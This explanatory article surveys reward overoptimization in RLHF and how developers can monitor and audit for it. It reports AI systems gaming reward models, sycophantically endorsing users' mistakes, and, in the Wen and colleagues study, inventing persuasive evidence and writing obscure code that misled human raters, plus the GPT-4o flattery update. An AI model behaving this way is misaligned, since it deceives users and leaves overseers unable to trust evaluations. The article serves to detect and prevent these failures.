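The second project, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), used people both to label the training pairs and to judge the trained 7-billion-parameter models. As the models reached higher proxy rewards, their win rates with people rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced people in both roles, the decline disappeared. Best-of-1,024 sampling scored much higher than PPO with GPT-4, but people gave PPO a win rate of 55.1% and best-of-1,024 only 50.7%.

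Ordinary agreement tests would not have revealed the problem. The GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person. But GPT-4 was far more consistent than people, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. The decline returned when they used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Noise can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels. Still, a developer who labels and evaluates with the same judge may see no peak and keep training past the point where people would have stopped.

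### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, but it may not reduce overoptimization at a given distance. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty ended the movement sooner, much as early stopping would, and the proxy score overstated quality by more at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance, though it may require more training steps.

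In either case someone has to choose the penalty's strength. In the three-answer example the best β is about 0.04, but only the true quality column shows that. A KL limit from best-of-n sampling does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement.

Early stopping on human judgements addresses this directly, because people rate the current policy's answers. The evidence that it works is mostly indirect. The human studies found a peak, so stopping there would have helped, but the researchers identified it only afterwards. They did not test how reliably a team could spot it from a few hundred labels during a run.

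### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

Several reward models may disagree about an unfamiliar answer even if they agree about ordinary ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using that disagreement as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three models score answers A and C like this:

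| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.620 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.602 |

The average still ranks C first, while the two pessimistic rules rank A first. If all three models had scored C at 0.64, none of these rules would have caught the error. Models trained on the same labels from the same starting network are likely to share such mistakes.

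Subtracting the variance also has a theoretical basis. Instead of a single score, let the reward model give a probability distribution over scores r, and let an imagined adversary shift that distribution, paying a KL cost for each shift. The worst case is

−τ × log(average of exp(−r/τ))

where τ sets the price of shifting. For a bell curve this equals the average minus variance/(2τ). *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) brings pessimism to DPO, on the grounds that both DPO and ordinary RLHF treat an uncertain reward estimate as if it were exact.

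Pessimism can go too far because it also penalises good but unfamiliar answers. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two kinds of protection. Value-robust training maximises the policy's reward under the worst plausible scores. Regret-robust training minimises how far the policy could fall short of the best policy for the same scores.

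Suppose the proxy scores in the three-answer example could be wrong by a total of 0.1, and ignore the starting probabilities. Plain maximisation always gives C. Value-robust training gives A and C half the time each, even though their scores differ slightly. Regret-robust training gives A 40% of the time and C 60%, so it still leans towards the answer with the highest proxy score. That is a mistake here, but it helps when the proxy ranks the answers correctly.

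Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with each method, using five runs per method and a larger reward model as the gold standard.

| Method | Peak gain in gold score | Gain in proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
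| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret-robust | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The regret-robust version in the table allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from its starting point. It was the only safeguard here to beat plain GRPO, but its advantage may come partly from tuning with the gold model. That model supplied no training rewards, but the team used it to estimate the size of the proxy's errors and to tune the method's settings. A developer without a gold model would need human labels for both. The peaks also don't measure any protection that ensembles provide after the peak, because they are based on stopping each run at the right moment.

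### Retraining the reward model on new answers

If people label the policy's new answers and the developer retrains the reward model, it can learn that C is poor. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If a policy covers distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted extra gain is

b × d × log k

The second round adds 0.69 × b × d, the third adds 0.41 × b × d, and the fourth adds 0.29 × b × d, so each round adds less than the one before.

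Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains flattened after three rounds, as the formula would suggest, and a little overoptimization remained.

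Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round. Averaging the old and new reward models fell short of this when each had 70 million parameters, but came close when each had 160 million.

The policy's starting point in each round also matters. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, but this worked worst in the experiment. A policy that had overoptimized early did not recover even with a better reward model, partly because its answers had become less varied. Restarting from the supervised model each time was most reliable, although it discards the previous round's training. Starting from a blend of old and new weights improved the average run but did not fix the worst ones.

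*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small, repeated updates to the reward model during policy training, using information from the policy. These updates could help the reward model adapt to unfamiliar answers, but information from the policy cannot replace human judgements of those answers.

### A monitoring routine

Before training, the developer sets aside some prompts for monitoring and some preference labels for a second reward model. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one to train the policy. If the first model's score rises during training but the second's does not, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the first model. The second model won't reveal faults that the raters missed in both halves.

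1. **Log the cheap signals often.** Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies every 300 steps. The log should include both reward models' scores on the monitoring prompts, the KL divergence, average length, the refusal rate and the share of answers with the same opening. A sudden jump in KL divergence may also mean a bug.
2. **Space the human checks by distance.** Early gains grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so checks at divergences of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are more informative than checks at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew with roughly the square of the number of steps, so equally spaced steps give about the same schedule.
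3. **Have people compare the new checkpoint with the best earlier one.** With 500 comparisons, the standard error is 2.2 points. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference and subtracting the two win rates would raise it to 3.2 points.
4. **Run the proxy on the same pairs.** Falling agreement with people is an early warning that accuracy on the old test set cannot give. Even for DPO's implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the policy's win rate among models of the same size.

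In *AlpacaFarm*, 805 human comparisons cost $242. At that rate, each check of 500 comparisons would cost about $150, and at a dollar a label it would cost $500. Either is small next to the cost of a long training run, so it makes sense to add a check whenever the two reward models diverge or answers suddenly grow longer.

| Proxy reward | People's verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Prefer the new checkpoint | Continue |
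| Rising, but agreeing less with people | Still prefer the new checkpoint | Label more new answers and retrain the reward model before continuing |
| Rising | No clear preference | Buy more labels, and stop if the tie persists |
| Rising | Prefer the earlier checkpoint | Stop and go back to the earlier checkpoint |
| Flat or falling | Prefer the earlier checkpoint | Pause and look for a bug or unstable training |

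Wahi also proposes a rising proxy score with falling independent quality as the signal of overoptimization. He adds that an exploit can raise the score and leave quality unchanged, so a persistent tie in quality is a reason to stop. In one case he reports, a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

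With 500 comparisons, a win rate below about 45.5% for the new checkpoint is reasonably clear evidence of a decline. But over ten checks, a run whose quality never changed would still have about a one-in-five chance of falling below that threshold at least once. The developer should therefore pause training and collect a second sample of comparisons before discarding a checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also favours lucky results. If ten equally good checkpoints each had 500 comparisons with the same reference, the top one would look about 3 percentage points better than it was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system on held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Those judgements should have played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

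## Checking the trained model when raters' approval can mislead

Held-out human judgements can show that a policy has exploited its reward model only if the raters notice what is wrong with its answers. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, or miss an error in the time they have, their judgements will match the reward model's scores and the problem will go undetected.

### Labels that favour agreement

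Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

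To find out whether preference labels encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

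The team then tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared a convincing answer that endorsed the user's mistake with one that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held these beliefs, and they had no fact-checking tools, so some probably couldn't tell which answer was right.

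Training on such a reward does not always make a model more sycophantic. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made a policy less likely to repeat users' mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning made it more likely to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, agreement with a false belief increases exactly when the average of

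exp(reward / β)

is higher among the reference policy's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. Suppose 30% of the answers agree with the user, all of these score 1.2, and all the corrections score 1.0. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, and 76% of answers now agree.

For each of a set of prompts containing a mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop the increase. It would be 0.2 in the example. They did not train a model with this penalty. The penalty requires a detector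 that recognises agreement with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

Sycophancy has sources other than preference labels. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects mostly appeared in later training. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew from fine-tuning until release. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models that answered without reasoning first. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy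 Claims about Language Models*, write that research on sycophancy does not check how people perceive the answers it labels sycophantic.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

Raters can also approve of wrong answers that have nothing to do with their beliefs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with independently known answers to test whether ordinary training makes errors harder to catch. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the benchmark's tests.

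For the reading task, the team ran PPO with two different reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments from the same task. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. The team chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

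Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. Nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
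| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which re-examines the Chatbot Arena result, reports the change as −1.8 points. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than random guessing between the two answers.

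The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

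These experiments used small models that are long out of date, and the programming reward deliberately copied a shortcut that raters take. A newer study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the difficulty persists. In it, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the drop could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped.

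The same study used language models as raters to follow the effect of each training stage. It looked at cases where a rater had accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem without seeing the justification. When shown the justification, raters caught 71.7% of these errors after supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3.1, but only 60.2% after DPO. But the two versions make different errors, and the later version's may simply be harder to catch.

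### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

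Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, and those users seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the test results, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. But OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, so this test partly repeated the evidence the model had trained on.

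The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to treating problems such as deception and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

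Meta described a similar kind of training in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

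The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When optimized too far, the model kept ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart as they close a conversation. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them. Yet it would have passed a test of agreement with people, because across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

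### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case, distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them. The ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful advice, because people who rely heavily on an assistant may also be more inclined to praise it.

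Experiments give firmer evidence that approval can mislead. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to resolve it than people who used a less sycophantic one. Yet those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

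Approval also depends on what people expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 participants one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page that described their model accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using the model, those who had read the stronger description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the weaker one. The gap narrowed after participants completed three tasks with the model, but it did not close. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not on the description. Participants' impressions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and their performance on the tasks did not predict the change.

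Language models are poor at predicting what users approve of. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. To attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Users gave more votes to answers with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and slightly fewer to those with explicit reasoning. A predictor fitted to the models' answers failed on real ones, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10.

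A developer could correct this by training the judge on real votes. But votes measure engagement, not whether an answer helped anyone, and the correction might train the policy to leave out evidence.

### Giving raters tools, critiques or more time

The programming students in the study by Wen and colleagues could already write and run their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more errors. More time may still help, since the correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results can't show how much time would be enough.

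Another option is to have a second model point out possible errors in the answer for the rater to check. According to Wen and colleagues, most work on such assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This approach had been almost perfect at finding faults that researchers planted in another model, but it did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary training.

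The results from *Justified or Just Convincing?* suggest that a useful critique needs more than better wording. Rewriting a justification in another style did not help raters, and neither did making its wording reflect how confident the model should be. Comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem helped in mathematics, and outside fact-checking helped with factual questions. The raters in these tests were language models, so the benefit to people is less certain. Still, a critique that points to a failing test or a source gives raters something to verify, so they don't have to rely on a fluent objection that may be merely persuasive.

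### Choosing better judges and better moments

Experts know more than ordinary raters but may still disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers using a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rubric's factors, on a correlation measure that equals 1 when ratings match perfectly. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal.

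The disagreement was systematic. Raters' averages differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale because, according to interviews, they had different priorities: immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view. The study used only three psychiatrists and invented prompts, so it can't show how common each view is. Experts are still the obvious people to check a drug dose, but on questions like these, developers need to keep the separate ratings and have someone decide which approach the model should follow.

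Measuring a later outcome avoids relying on a first impression. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that a 10-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But users may return without benefiting, since people also said they would return to the sycophantic model. It is better to ask users about the result itself, such as whether the code still works a month later or whether they regret sending the message. These answers arrive slowly, and the people who reply may not be typical.

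Developers can also recruit raters who took no part in training, to check whether the policy has merely learned the habits of particular raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training is less likely to produce sycophancy when raters do not label answers to their own prompts. Using independent raters is not enough, though, because the trained models in Wen and colleagues' study misled raters who had not supplied the training labels.

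### A final audit

A final audit can start with a blind comparison between the new model and the one it would replace. New raters see both answers in random order, without model names or any claim that one is an upgrade. The prompts should come from real use and include requests for personal advice, which OpenAI said had not been a primary focus before the GPT-4o update. Because this comparison only measures which model people prefer, the audit also needs a test of whether the preferred answers are better.

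For that test, the same raters judge answers to questions whose correct answers the developer already knows. Overall approval is

share correct × approval of correct answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

Suppose the old and new models are each right half the time, and raters approve of 80% of correct answers from each. If raters approve of 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 65% of the new one's, total approval rises from 60% to 72.5% without any gain in accuracy. The audit should therefore report approval of wrong answers separately. With 200 wrong answers from each model, a 10-point rise in that approval rate is about two standard errors, so detecting a smaller change requires a larger sample.

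Some of these questions should test for sycophancy. The developer can ask each one neutrally, then with a wrong suggestion from the user, and then object after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues found that released models adopted the user's wrong answer on 12–52% of questions they could answer correctly when the suggestion came with the question, but on 61–100% when it came afterwards. The test also needs cases in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user is right, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

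Results by rater group can reveal harm that the average hides, but they also produce false alarms. If a developer checks ten independent groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck alone, so a bad result in one group needs a repeat test. For high-stakes topics, the developer should read every answer that any expert rated as dangerous, even if the other experts approved of it.

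The developer should set the conditions for blocking a release before seeing the results. It seems enough to block a release if raters approve of wrong answers clearly more often than they did with the old model, if the new model gives up correct answers or endorses users' mistakes more often, or if a repeat test confirms serious harm to one group. If experienced testers feel that something is wrong but can't say what, the release should wait until someone has turned their concern into a test and run it. A higher win rate should not override any of these, since users' approval was OpenAI's reason for releasing the April update.
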